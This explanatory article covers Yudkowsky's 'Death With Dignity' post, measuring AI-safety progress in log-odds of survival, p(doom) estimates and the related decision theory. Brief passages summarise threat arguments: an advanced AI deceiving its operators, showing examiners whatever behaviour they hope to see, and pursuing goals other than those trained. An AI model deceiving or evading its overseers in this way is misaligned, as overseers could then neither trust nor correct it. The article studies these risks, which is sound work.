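# Measuring AI safety progress in log-odds of survival when catastrophe seems near-certain

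## What did MIRI's 2022 "Death With Dignity" post propose?

In early April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, published "Death With Dignity." He had come to think that humanity would almost certainly not survive building machines much more capable than people. He suggested that anyone who agreed should stop judging their work by whether it would save the world and instead ask how much it raised the log-odds of survival, a quantity he called dignity. On the log-odds scale, moving from one chance in a million to two in a million counts for practically as much as moving from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

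Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity at large, intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across all kinds of tasks, and superintelligence is one that far exceeds them. A catastrophe estimate, often written p(doom), is one person's probability that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away its control of the future. Because there are no past cases to base it on, the estimate reflects how strongly that person believes a catastrophe will happen, and well-informed people's estimates differ widely.

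*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), published on 5 June, two months after the post, lists his reasons for thinking catastrophe nearly certain. He argued that science normally advances through failed attempts, but a failure with a dangerously capable AI kills everybody, so alignment has to work on the first attempt that matters. Time is also limited because hardware and algorithms spread. He supposed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Building only weak, safe systems would not solve this, because they could not stop a careless developer. Somebody would need an AI strong enough to halt every rival project, and an AI that strong is itself dangerous. Training also does not reliably instill the goal it rewards. His usual example is that evolution selected humans for their number of descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Nobody can tell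 what a trained network is planning from the numbers inside it, and a clever enough system could show its examiners whatever behavior they hoped to see.

Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle, and that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build a safe superintelligence in about six months. His bar for success was also low. In *AGI ruin* he wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and that anyone whose AI left any survivors had solved alignment.

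### From a turn of phrase to a unit

Yudkowsky was using the word "dignity" several months before the post, at a low point for MIRI. The institute had made a large research push in 2020 and 2021. An employee later wrote, in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, that the push still seemed the right bet but that essentially nothing had come of it. In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took anonymous questions from invited guests in a chatroom, and MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One guest asked what he would have researchers work on if he were dictator. He first answered that he did not know. He saw no way to avoid catastrophe through hard work alone, so he suggested hoping for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that showed his picture of the problem to be wrong in a helpful way, and preparing for it by "Trying to die with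 more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events that is most likely under a person's own model, and under Yudkowsky's model everybody dies.

When a guest asked what this looked like in practice, he had few suggestions. AI companies might publish less or agree not to race one another, and national-security officials might persuade their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch. He was not sure that anyone could do these things, and he said none of them would save people without progress on alignment, where he did not know what to try himself. MIRI's summary of the exchange is somewhat firmer. It suggests building the capacity to run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them, encouraging secrecy in general, and finding exceptional researchers with new ideas.

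In the following months MIRI released a long series of conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, several of whom disagreed with him. In these he used dignity to grade imagined disasters. In one example, an early AI begins to avoid actions its operators would object to. In the scenario he thought most likely, the operators congratulate themselves on a well-behaved machine. In a more dignified one, they recognize the warning, stop, and try to fix the problem, but they or somebody else still destroys the world. He ranked laboratory practices in the same way. Training an AI on the scenarios its makers should have held back for testing was undignified, watching it fail the test and going ahead anyway was worse, and never having thought of separating training and testing scenarios was worse still. In the last conversation, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, which MIRI published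 on 2 March 2022, Yudkowsky sketched an end of the world and explained that he had picked a version with an unrealistic amount of dignity, since in a realistic one people would die much faster.

Used this way, "dignity" ranks failures from the oblivious to the nearly competent but doesn't measure the distance between them. The April post supplied a unit for that distance, the log-odds of survival.

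### The argument of the post

Yudkowsky opened by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and that nobody else was going to. He illustrated how the failure would unfold with the work of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. At best, he wrote, that work would let somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do about it, and nobody would know. They would carry on because rivals were close behind and the evidence was uncertain.

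A project's probability of success follows an S-shaped curve as its position improves, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Yudkowsky placed humanity far down the flat part at the bottom, where doubling the chance of survival takes it only "from 0% to 0%". Because people find it hard to keep working for a gain they cannot see, he proposed that they replace the goal of survival, above all emotionally, with the achievable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would.

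At first, dignity sounds like a matter of honor in the post. Yudkowsky wrote about how humanity's tombstone would look, and he thought it better for a laboratory's managers to hear a warning and find plausible reasons to ignore it than for nobody to have tried to warn them. He then admitted to a "real subtext". His model of AI was bound to be wrong somewhere, and if it was wrong in a way that made survival easier, humanity's ability to use the opening would depend on how much dignity it had accumulated by then. He told readers not to count on this, because surprises in a difficult project tend to make it harder.

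Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, the logarithm of the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe. A project that doubles a minute chance of survival adds one bit. He granted that enough projects adding enough bits would mean humanity survived, but he expected only a handful of projects to add a few bits each, while further bad news made the situation look worse than before.

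The honorable and numerical senses of "dignity" do not fit together perfectly. Yudkowsky counted as a dignified failure a heroic attempt at a warning method that might have worked but, because of some late technical change, had no real chance. Judged by how things turned out, such an attempt adds nothing to the odds of survival. It earns a fraction of a bit only if scored by what people could reasonably believe beforehand, and the definition does not specify whose probability to use, or when. He also promised each contributor a hundred personal points for every point they won for the species. He gave no derivation for that exchange rate, and it is best read as encouragement.

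In the second half of the post, Yudkowsky answers imagined questions about how to behave. He justifies several answers twice, first by what dignity requires and then by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He says dignity does not mean accepting death calmly, since that would not raise the log-odds, though he allowed himself to try a little less hard after partly burning himself out. He also rejects acting as if a favorite scheme must succeed because all is lost otherwise. He argues that screaming in the streets is wrong because it makes people who expect catastrophe look like fools. He also considers it wrong to lie to keep spirits up or attract resources, because people who had to cooperate at short notice when an opportunity came would have no reason to trust a liar.

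One questioner asked whether talking plainly about a hopeless situation might drive some readers to desperate acts. Yudkowsky answered that he had tried for years not to panic people and that it had not particularly worked. He thought that in any world that still had a real chance, people survived partly because they had talked about the danger. He expected to behave decently himself because he believed no extreme and unethical act would actually save the world. He offered dignity as a quick rule for people who lose sight of indirect consequences once they start to calculate, such as someone who thinks that caring about outcomes means they should rob a bank and give the money to the poor.

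### How much of it was a joke

The post is dated 1 April, and its last imagined questioner asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" and explains that it previews what somebody might need to say later if matters really got that desperate. When the questioner is relieved, Yudkowsky says that only the questioner can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to figure out what is true.

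Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained which parts were jokes in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, read and endorsed. He said the jokes were the title, which announced death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and that last answer. He pointed out that neither a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe nor a way of framing one's feelings is a strategy. He said the rest stated what Yudkowsky believed, with no more hyperbole than his posts usually contain, and that "0%" loosely meant a very small number. At least one reader replied that joking about which parts were jokes had made the confusion predictable.

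Bensinger then responded to possible interpretations of the announcement, saying that MIRI's research leadership did, on balance, think humanity's chance of success was very low and would make decisions accordingly. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, would not require researchers to think in terms of dignity, and would update toward optimism if the situation improved. This pessimism was not new. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares gave only a 5% chance that programmers would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, but later fell back. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post when he did because he and Soares had become even more pessimistic, less sure which actions would help, and more hopeful about candid public conversation.

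### Five answers from MIRI

Bensinger rejected the claim that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%. He cited a survey he had run in May 2021 and published as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. He had sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Five respondents named MIRI as their employer, out of 17 recipients there. Their answers to the second question were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, while the median answer across all respondents was about 30%.

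That question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, which is not the same as asking about extinction. One respondent complained that this could describe either a destroyed world or a splendid one that might have been better still. The question also left out disasters in which an AI does what a malicious owner wants. An answer of 70% therefore does not translate into a 30% chance of survival.

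Bensinger needed only one counterexample to refute a claim about everyone, and three of the five answers were counterexamples. The five answers are much weaker evidence of how opinion was distributed at MIRI. If the respondents had been drawn at random from the 17, the chance that all of them fell on the same side of the median colleague would be under 2%, and one could say with some confidence that MIRI's median lay between 66% and 98%, which is already a wide range. But the respondents chose to answer, and Bensinger warned that they might be much gloomier or much more hopeful than the team as a whole. The survey also predates the post by eleven months, though he doubted that views had changed much in between.

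### Catastrophe estimates since then

Yudkowsky remains near the top of the range. A reporter who profiled him in September 2025 recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky had put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. In the same year Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title is a conditional, and a conditional is only one factor in a catastrophe estimate:

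p(doom) ≈ P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, if someone builds it)

A person who gives the second factor 95% and the first 50% gets about 48%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, uses this distinction to defend the book against a critical review. He describes its authors, and himself, as very pessimistic. But the authors do not think it is easy to predict whether humanity will build superintelligence soon, and MIRI's greatest hope is a global ban that gives alignment research more time. MIRI's official statement, *The Problem* (2024, last revised in December 2025), is also conditional. In it, MIRI's scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade. Yudkowsky's tone was more fatalistic in 2022, when he wrote that if DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year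 later.

Other people's estimates of P(doom) cover nearly the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) begins with two extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Liron Shapira puts his own estimate at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), though he counts himself a follower of Yudkowsky's thinking. Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, gave an estimate of 10% on Shapira's debate program, in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. The economist Noah Smith returned to the program in 2026 to explain why he had changed his mind, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. The title of an earlier debate gave his figure as 0.1%; if he started from there, he is now near 1%.

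Harms was replying to a review by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and who estimated the risk of AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. The blogger multiplied five probabilities: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that humanity doesn't shut the project down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone. He called the result an insane level of risk to live with. Harms objects that almost anything looks improbable once someone has split it into enough stages and assigned a middling probability to each. The same method can also make doom look likely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each separate year, the chance of doom over a century is 63%.

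In surveys, machine-learning researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI far below MIRI's estimate. Half of the respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey addresses a related worry, that unconcerned people gave up partway. About 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. Even if all the dropouts were among the least worried, the true median would be at about the 45th or 47th percentile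 of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. That calculation cannot account for people like Dietterich who never started, and the answers are now three years old.

People's p(doom) estimates differ partly because they are estimating different things. *Stop talking about p(doom)* notes that some mean the chance that AI ever kills humanity, while others include nuclear war and climate change. Yudkowsky dislikes the figure too. In an August 2025 thread, reproduced as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he complained that he had spent two decades getting people at parties to stop trading invented dates for AI's arrival, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

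## How is progress counted in log-odds?

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds a tenth of a percentage point, and so does raising it from 50% to 50.1%. On Yudkowsky's scale, the first gain is one bit and the second is about 0.006 of a bit.

### Odds and bits

Write p for the probability that humanity survives. Then:

odds of survival = p / (1 − p)

log-odds of survival, in bits = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

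At p = 25%, survival is a third as likely as catastrophe, so the odds are 1/3 and the log-odds are −1.58 bits. At 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Doubling the odds always adds one bit. Log-odds of x bits correspond to a probability of p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−x)). Statisticians call the log-odds function the logit and usually take the natural logarithm, which changes only the size of the unit, to 1.44 bits.

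| Chance of survival | Odds (survival : catastrophe) | Log-odds in bits | Chance after one more bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 : 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | −6.63 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1 : 19 | −4.25 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% |
| 25% | 1 : 3 | −1.58 | 40% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 75% | 3 : 1 | +1.58 | 85.7% |
| 90% | 9 : 1 | +3.17 | 94.7% |
| 95% | 19 : 1 | +4.25 | 97.4% |
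| 99% | 99 : 1 | +6.63 | 99.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 : 1 | +9.96 | 99.95% |

Someone who puts the chance of survival at 0.1% is about 10 bits short of even odds. Ten doublings of the odds raise that chance to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.1, 6.0, 11.4, 20.4, 33.9 and finally 50.6%. The first five doublings together add three percentage points, and the last five add more than 47.

Doubling a small probability nearly doubles the odds, because 1 − p stays close to 1. Going from p to 2p adds 1 + log₂((1 − p)/(1 − 2p)) bits, which is 1.001 bits starting from 0.1%, 1.17 from 10%, 1.58 from 25% and 2.58 from 40%. Doubling from 50% would mean certainty, which is infinitely many bits away. The two kinds of doubling are easy to confuse. One forum commenter asked another why his catastrophe estimate had dropped from 85% to 70%, and called the change a doubling of the odds of avoiding doom. The probability of avoiding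 it had doubled, from 15% to 30%, but the odds had risen 2.4 times, which is 1.28 bits.

The scale also separates chances that all round to zero. When Yudkowsky wrote of going "from 0% to 0%", the commenter Raemon could not tell whether he meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001, which are 3, 10 and 27 bits short of even odds. Bensinger said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's estimate were as low as one in a billion, or 30 bits short. One in 100,000, or 17 bits short, was much lower than his own estimate but did not strike him as a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky forecast that a handful of projects might add a few bits each, and how much that would help depends on the starting chance. If nothing else changed, five projects adding two bits each would raise the chance of survival from 0.001 to about even, but from 0.00000001 to only about one in 100,000.

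### The logistic success curve

The logistic success curve plots probability against log-odds. It is almost flat at −10 bits, where the probability is 0.1%. The probability rises to 3% at −5 bits, 11% at −3, 50% at zero, 89% at +3 and 97% at +5, then levels off just under 100%. The curve is about 250 times steeper at 50% than at 0.1%. One bit adds at most 17 percentage points, when it raises the probability from 41% to 59%.

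If the vertical axis is also in log-odds, the S-curve becomes a straight line, and Yudkowsky defined his unit by that property. The straight line follows from arithmetic, but it is an assumption, which could be wrong, that alignment work moves humanity along the horizontal axis at a steady rate, so that equal amounts of good research add equal numbers of bits.

In December 2020, Adam Howes, then at Imperial College London, wrote *Defence from extinction and log-odds*. He wanted to convert the probability of extinction into a number x such that people should be prepared to spend the same amount on each reduction of x by one. He considered the logit because it stretches out the probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can matter a great deal. Almost all the change in probability happens between −5 and +5 in natural units (about 7 bits either side of even odds), which correspond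 to 0.7% and 99.3%. But many other functions also stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Howes concluded that people use the logit mostly for mathematical convenience, since it comes from the standard formula for a single yes-or-no event, and that this doesn't make it a truer picture of the world. He left his question open and wondered whether analysts would do better to treat probabilities and outcomes separately.

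### Christiano's case for the unit

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length in MIRI's published conversations, commented on the post that he disagreed with most of its empirical claims and disliked most of its words. But he liked the idea of valuing actions by how many bits of doom they remove. He thought this was the right way for a pessimist to prepare for good surprises, and tentatively a better way to get a sense of the size of effects and compare projects. His main reason was that bits make it easier for people with very different background views to talk, because they can agree that a result removes one bit of doom much more easily than they can agree that it cuts doom by half. Whether people should also try to maximize log-odds is a separate question.

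He gave an example. Suppose that he puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then solve a problem that both men consider extremely important, such as ontology identification, which means working out how the concepts inside a trained network correspond to the ones people use. The solution looks practical, and it suggests that other hard problems may be more tractable than people thought. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98%. Christiano's risk has fallen by half and Yudkowsky's by about a hundredth, so they seem to disagree about how good the news is. In log-odds of survival the gains are:

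Christiano: log₂(9/1) − log₂(4/1) = 1.17 bits

Yudkowsky: log₂(2/98) − log₂(1/99) = 1.01 bits

The two differ by 8.6 bits on humanity's odds of survival, but by only 0.16 bits on how much the result improved them. Christiano concluded that people were confusing how much a piece of work helps with how doomed humanity is anyway. He thought that bits mostly captured how much the work helps, and that the real disagreement was about how doomed humanity is.

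Christiano made up all four numbers, including Yudkowsky's, so the example shows that two such people could agree about bits, not that they usually do. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky recalled that MIRI had picked its early research topics partly because it did not think other people's work was helping much, which is a disagreement about bits. The example also combines an achievement, solving ontology identification, with a hint that the remaining problems are easier than people feared. The hint only reveals how hard those problems already were. Both would change an estimate, but a measure meant to credit people for their work should count the hint only to the extent that they can use it.

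Another commenter explained why bits carry over from one person to another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if humanity is going to survive than if it is not. Taking logarithms turns multiplying the odds by this ratio into addition, so a given piece of evidence adds the same number of bits whatever the old odds were. Evidence that is four times as probable if humanity survives adds two bits, which raises a 1% probability of survival to 3.9% and a 50% probability to 80%. People who agree on the ratio can therefore judge one piece of evidence without first settling everything else they believe.

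The commenter illustrated this with two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark, unable to see how many dials it has. They learn that the first digit is 3. Each dial has ten digits, so they have made log₂10, or 3.32, bits of progress. If one person believes the lock has three dials and the other believes it has ten, the first thinks they need another 6.64 bits and the second thinks they need about 30, but they agree on the progress made so far. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, so nobody has to write down a formula for good behavior. The commenter suggested that optimists and pessimists might similarly agree that this technique is a good piece of the puzzle to have, even if it gives the pessimists little encouragement.

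Another version of the idea uses no logarithms. A plane has crashed in the ocean, and the survivors know that the shore lies to the west but not how far. An optimist thinks it is just over the horizon and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles off, but they agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west. The analogy leaves out a large part of the difficulty, because the swimmers know which way to go. If they disagreed about the direction, they could not agree on whether they had made progress. Alignment researchers often disagree about the direction, and in 2021 Yudkowsky himself did not know what they should work on.

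### A model in which the unit works

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, turned the distance to the shore into a small mathematical model. Alignment succeeds if the quality of humanity's research, Q, exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will turn out to be, so Q has a probability distribution. Suppose that it is a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, with center m and spread s. Better research moves the center upward. For a logistic distribution, the probability that Q exceeds T is:

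P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s))

Dividing this by the probability of failure gives the odds, which simplify to e^((m − T)/s). Taking the logarithm in base 2 gives:

log-odds in bits = (m − T) / (s ln 2)

Because the threshold is only subtracted, raising m by one unit adds 1/(s ln 2) bits wherever the threshold lies, which was Kwa's point. The uncertainty could equally be about the threshold, since success depends only on the gap between Q and T.

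With a spread of 10 units, each unit of quality adds 0.144 bits to the log-odds of survival. An optimist who puts survival at 80% expects the quality of research to be 14 units above the threshold, and a pessimist at 1% expects it to be 46 units below. If the research improves by seven units, both gain 1.01 bits, which raises the optimist's estimate to 89% and the pessimist's to 2%. These figures are nearly the same as those in Christiano's example.

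This works only if the two share the same spread. Somebody twice as unsure how the research will turn out, with a spread of 20, gets half as many bits from the same improvement. So people who agree completely about a piece of research can disagree about its dignity points because one is more confident than the other, in either direction.

A unit of quality is also different from a unit of effort. The thousandth researcher in a field usually adds less than the tenth, because others have already taken the best opportunities. If a field starts 10 bits short of even odds and gains one bit of quality each time its accumulated work doubles, it would have to multiply that work by about a thousand to close the gap.

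### Other kinds of uncertainty

Kwa needed the logistic distribution to make the threshold cancel out. Other bell-shaped curves look much the same in the middle but behave differently in the tails, where a pessimist thinks humanity is. For example, an improvement that raises an optimist's chance of survival from 80% to 90% is a gain of 1.17 bits whichever curve is used. For a pessimist who starts at 1% with the same spread, the gain from the same improvement depends on the curve.

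| Distribution of the uncertainty | Pessimist's chance afterwards | Bits gained by the pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.2% | 1.17 |
| Normal | 3.0% | 1.60 |
| Cauchy (very fat tails) | 1.06% | 0.08 |

In a normal distribution, results become rare faster and faster away from the middle, so a step of the same size toward the middle adds more bits the further out it starts. Moving from four standard deviations short of the threshold to three adds 5.4 bits, and the next three steps add 4.1, 3.0 and 2.4. A pessimist with this kind of uncertainty should therefore give the same research advance more dignity points than an optimist does, although it raises the pessimist's probability of survival by much less.

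The Cauchy distribution has the opposite effect. Far from the center, the chance of landing beyond a given distance falls only in inverse proportion to that distance, so doubling the odds requires closing about half of the remaining gap. Somebody 10 units short gains 0.16 bits from the next unit, and somebody 100 units short gains 0.015. Someone who holds this distribution thinks alignment might be enormously harder or easier than expected. Their hope that it is easy is spread over such a wide range of possibilities that a single step covers very little of it. The optimist and the pessimist then differ by a factor of about 15 in how much credit they give the same work, so Christiano's common currency fails.

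It is hard to see what evidence could settle which distribution is right. Kwa has met a milder form of this problem with real data. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates how long a task an AI system can complete by fitting logistic curves to its successes and failures on many tasks. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa called the resulting figures for 20% and 80% success "kind of fake", because the curve has too few parameters to fit them separately. He wrote that reliability of 99% or more cannot be fit without much larger and better sets of tasks. METR can test a model again on another task, but humanity gets one attempt at superintelligence, so the shape of the curve around a 0.1% chance of survival has to be assumed.

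### When several things must all go right

Survival may depend on several requirements instead of one threshold. Perhaps researchers must solve the technical problem, and companies must then use the solution, and nobody else may build an unsafe system in the meantime. If these are independent, the probability of survival is the product of their probabilities, and it is the logarithms of the probabilities that add up:

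log₂ p = log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + …

The log-odds equal this sum minus log₂(1 − p). Howes derived the same relation for extinction and pointed out that the extra term is close to zero when p is small. Log-odds and log-probability are then practically interchangeable, but they differ noticeably when p is larger.

Suppose two people both give researchers a 10% chance of solving the technical problem, and the researchers then solve it. The pessimist gives everything else that has to go right a 1% chance, and the optimist gives it 90%. The pessimist's chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 1%, a gain of 3.3 bits of log-odds. The optimist's rises from 9% to 90%, a gain of 6.5 bits. The optimist's gain in log-odds is about twice the pessimist's, even though they agree on what the researchers accomplished. In log-probability, both gain 3.32 bits.

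The combination lock is a case of this kind, because it opens only if every digit is right. With three dials, the chance of guessing the combination rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, 1 in 10, and finally certainty as each digit becomes known. Each digit adds 3.32 bits of log-probability, as the commenter calculated, but in log-odds the digits add 3.33 bits, then 3.46, then an infinite number. The lock illustrates progress well when both people are near the bottom of the curve, but poorly for Christiano at 80%.

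A model can also place the requirements on catastrophe, so that it happens only if every safeguard fails. Howes was discussing such a model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, in which a disaster must begin, then grow, then overcome humanity's remaining resilience. The blogger who multiplied five probabilities to reach a 2.6% risk was reasoning the same way. In such a model, halving the chance that any one safeguard fails halves the risk. Somebody who starts at a 20% risk gains 1.17 bits from this, while somebody who starts at 99% sees the risk fall to 49.5% and gains 6.7 bits. A pessimist who accepts this model should therefore value highly any project that halves one safeguard's chance of failure. Yudkowsky's list of reasons for doom is much closer to a chain of requirements for survival, so he would not score the project that way.

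Requirements also make it hard to divide points among people. In Yudkowsky's DeepMind example, the warning achieves nothing because nobody has a remedy. Suppose that survival stands at 0.1% without a warning method or a remedy, stays there if researchers develop only one of them, and rises to 10% if they develop both. Developing both adds 6.8 bits. Whoever finishes second adds all of them, although the other contribution mattered just as much. If two teams independently develop the same warning method, the points count only once.

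### How good are the inputs?

Christiano's example, the lock, the swimmers and Kwa's model were all replies to Raemon, who wondered what log-odds added to ordinary talk about probability, beyond perhaps a more motivating unit. Raemon had never seen an argument about the chance of success rigorous enough to make real calculations worthwhile. After reading some of the replies, Raemon found it useful to have the same point in two different languages and understood the mathematics better.

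None of the replies contained a rigorous estimate. They showed that two people can compare their judgments of a piece of work without agreeing on the chance of survival, which is useful when their estimates differ so widely. But the ratio by which the work improves the odds is also a guess. If someone cannot tell whether a result multiplied the odds by 1.5 or by 3, they cannot tell whether it added 0.6 bits or 1.6. That may be precise enough to rank the result above a project worth a hundredth of a bit, but it is much too vague for a running total, since ten such results would take a 0.1% chance of survival to somewhere between 5% and 98%.

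## Is it rational to aim at log-odds rather than probability?

Under the usual theory of rational choice, researchers should maximize the probability of survival rather than the number of bits they add. The two aims sometimes lead to different choices, even when researchers know exactly how many bits each project would add.

### What expected utility requires

Suppose that survival and catastrophe are the only two outcomes, and write U for how good each one is. Then:

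expected utility = p × U(survival) + (1 − p) × U(catastrophe)

Expected utility is linear in the probability of survival. Each additional percentage point adds a hundredth of the gap between the utilities of survival and catastrophe, whether it takes humanity from 0% to 1% or from 50% to 51%. *The Bayesian Mindset* explains that several theorems support maximizing expected utility. People whose choices don't fit it end up with decisions that are inconsistent or self-defeating, or at least odd, such as choosing A from A and B but choosing B from A, B and C. To fit it, people don't have to write down any probabilities or utilities, as long as they choose as if they had.

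A rule of thumb is acceptable if it leads to the same choices as maximizing the probability of survival. Counting bits often does, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises. If one project would leave humanity with a 0.2% chance of survival and another with a 0.3% chance, a person counting bits and a person counting percentage points would both pick the second.

Bensinger thought this was all the post intended. He described maximizing dignity as a reframing of maximizing the probability that humanity survives and flourishes, meant to guard against wishful thinking. Another reader asked how the advice differed from "maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome. Someone answered that it was the same rule with a few additions. The additions, none of which requires log-odds, were that the starting chance is very low, that most plans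 that seem to offer a small but attractive chance are fake, and that many modest steps would make a real plan more likely to work if one turned up. A sensible president, for example, would not solve alignment but would be more likely to act on a scientist's warning.

Other readers took log-odds to be the goal itself. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish understood Yudkowsky to claim that we should maximize the log-odds of survival, and he objected only to the mindset. A commenter under the original post pointed out that a unit of measurement doesn't have to be a goal, since people count their wealth in dollars without caring equally about every dollar. Whether log-odds are the goal or only the unit matters when somebody averages over several possible chances of survival, or compares gains from different starting points. One bit adds 16.7 percentage points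 to a 50% chance of survival but only 0.1 to a 0.1% chance, so anyone whose goal was log-odds would value equally two gains in probability that differ 167-fold.

### Two kinds of distance

Yudkowsky had made this distinction himself in 2008, when he wrote about the Allais paradox. In his version, people choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and most take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000, and most choose the 33% chance of $27,000. No utilities for money are consistent with both choices. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first choice implies that U($24,000) > 33/34 × U($27,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives 0.34 × U($24,000) > 0.33 × U($27,000), which implies that the same people should prefer the 34% chance of $24,000.

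A trickster can make money from somebody with these preferences. Suppose a game has a 34% chance of continuing after a die roll, and a switch determines whether a player who gets through receives $24,000 or a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Before the roll, the player prefers the gamble and pays a penny to set the switch to it. If the game continues, the player prefers certainty and pays another penny to set it back. The player has lost two cents and learned only that the game continued, which was necessary for either setting to pay anything.

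A reader asked how this fit with Yudkowsky's earlier argument that the gap between 99% and certainty is much larger than the gap between 48% and 49%. Yudkowsky answered that the right measure of distance depends on its purpose. To measure the evidence needed to move from one probability to another, distance has to be in log-odds. For decisions, ordinary probability is the right measure, and the steps from 0 to 0.01, from 0.33 to 0.34, and from 0.99 to 1 are all equal. In log-odds, the step from 0.33 to 0.34 is 0.065 bits and the other two are infinite. Someone who used log-odds to make decisions would therefore give up anything for certainty, an extreme version of the mistake in the paradox.

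Another reader replied that ratios matter in the Allais example, since 33/34 is to 1 as 0.33 is to 0.34, and concluded that log-odds were right for decisions as well. The reader was right about ratios, because a person choosing between the same two prizes should choose the same way whenever the ratio of the prizes' probabilities is the same. But the conclusion about log-odds doesn't follow, because equal ratios are equal steps in log-probability, not in log-odds.

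Christiano uses bits to say how much a result helped, which is close to using log-odds to measure evidence, whereas choosing which project to fund is a decision.

### Preferring not to know

One commenter under the 2022 post showed that maximizing average log-odds can mean choosing a lower probability of survival. Suppose a gamble gives humanity an even chance of ending up with a 0.1% or a 1% probability of survival. The overall probability is 0.55%, so the gamble is better than a flat 0.5%. In log-odds, the two outcomes are −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30 bits, equivalent to a flat 0.32%. A flat 0.5% is −7.64 bits, so an agent maximizing average log-odds would choose it over the gamble.

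That choice also depends on when the agent does the calculation. Before anyone finds out which possibility is real, the lottery is a 0.55% chance, or −7.50 bits, which beats the flat 0.5%. The agent prefers the flat 0.5% only if it imagines learning the answer first and then averages the log-odds. The axioms behind expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, rule this out, because under them two gambles with the same overall chances of the same outcomes are equally good, whatever order the uncertainty resolves in.

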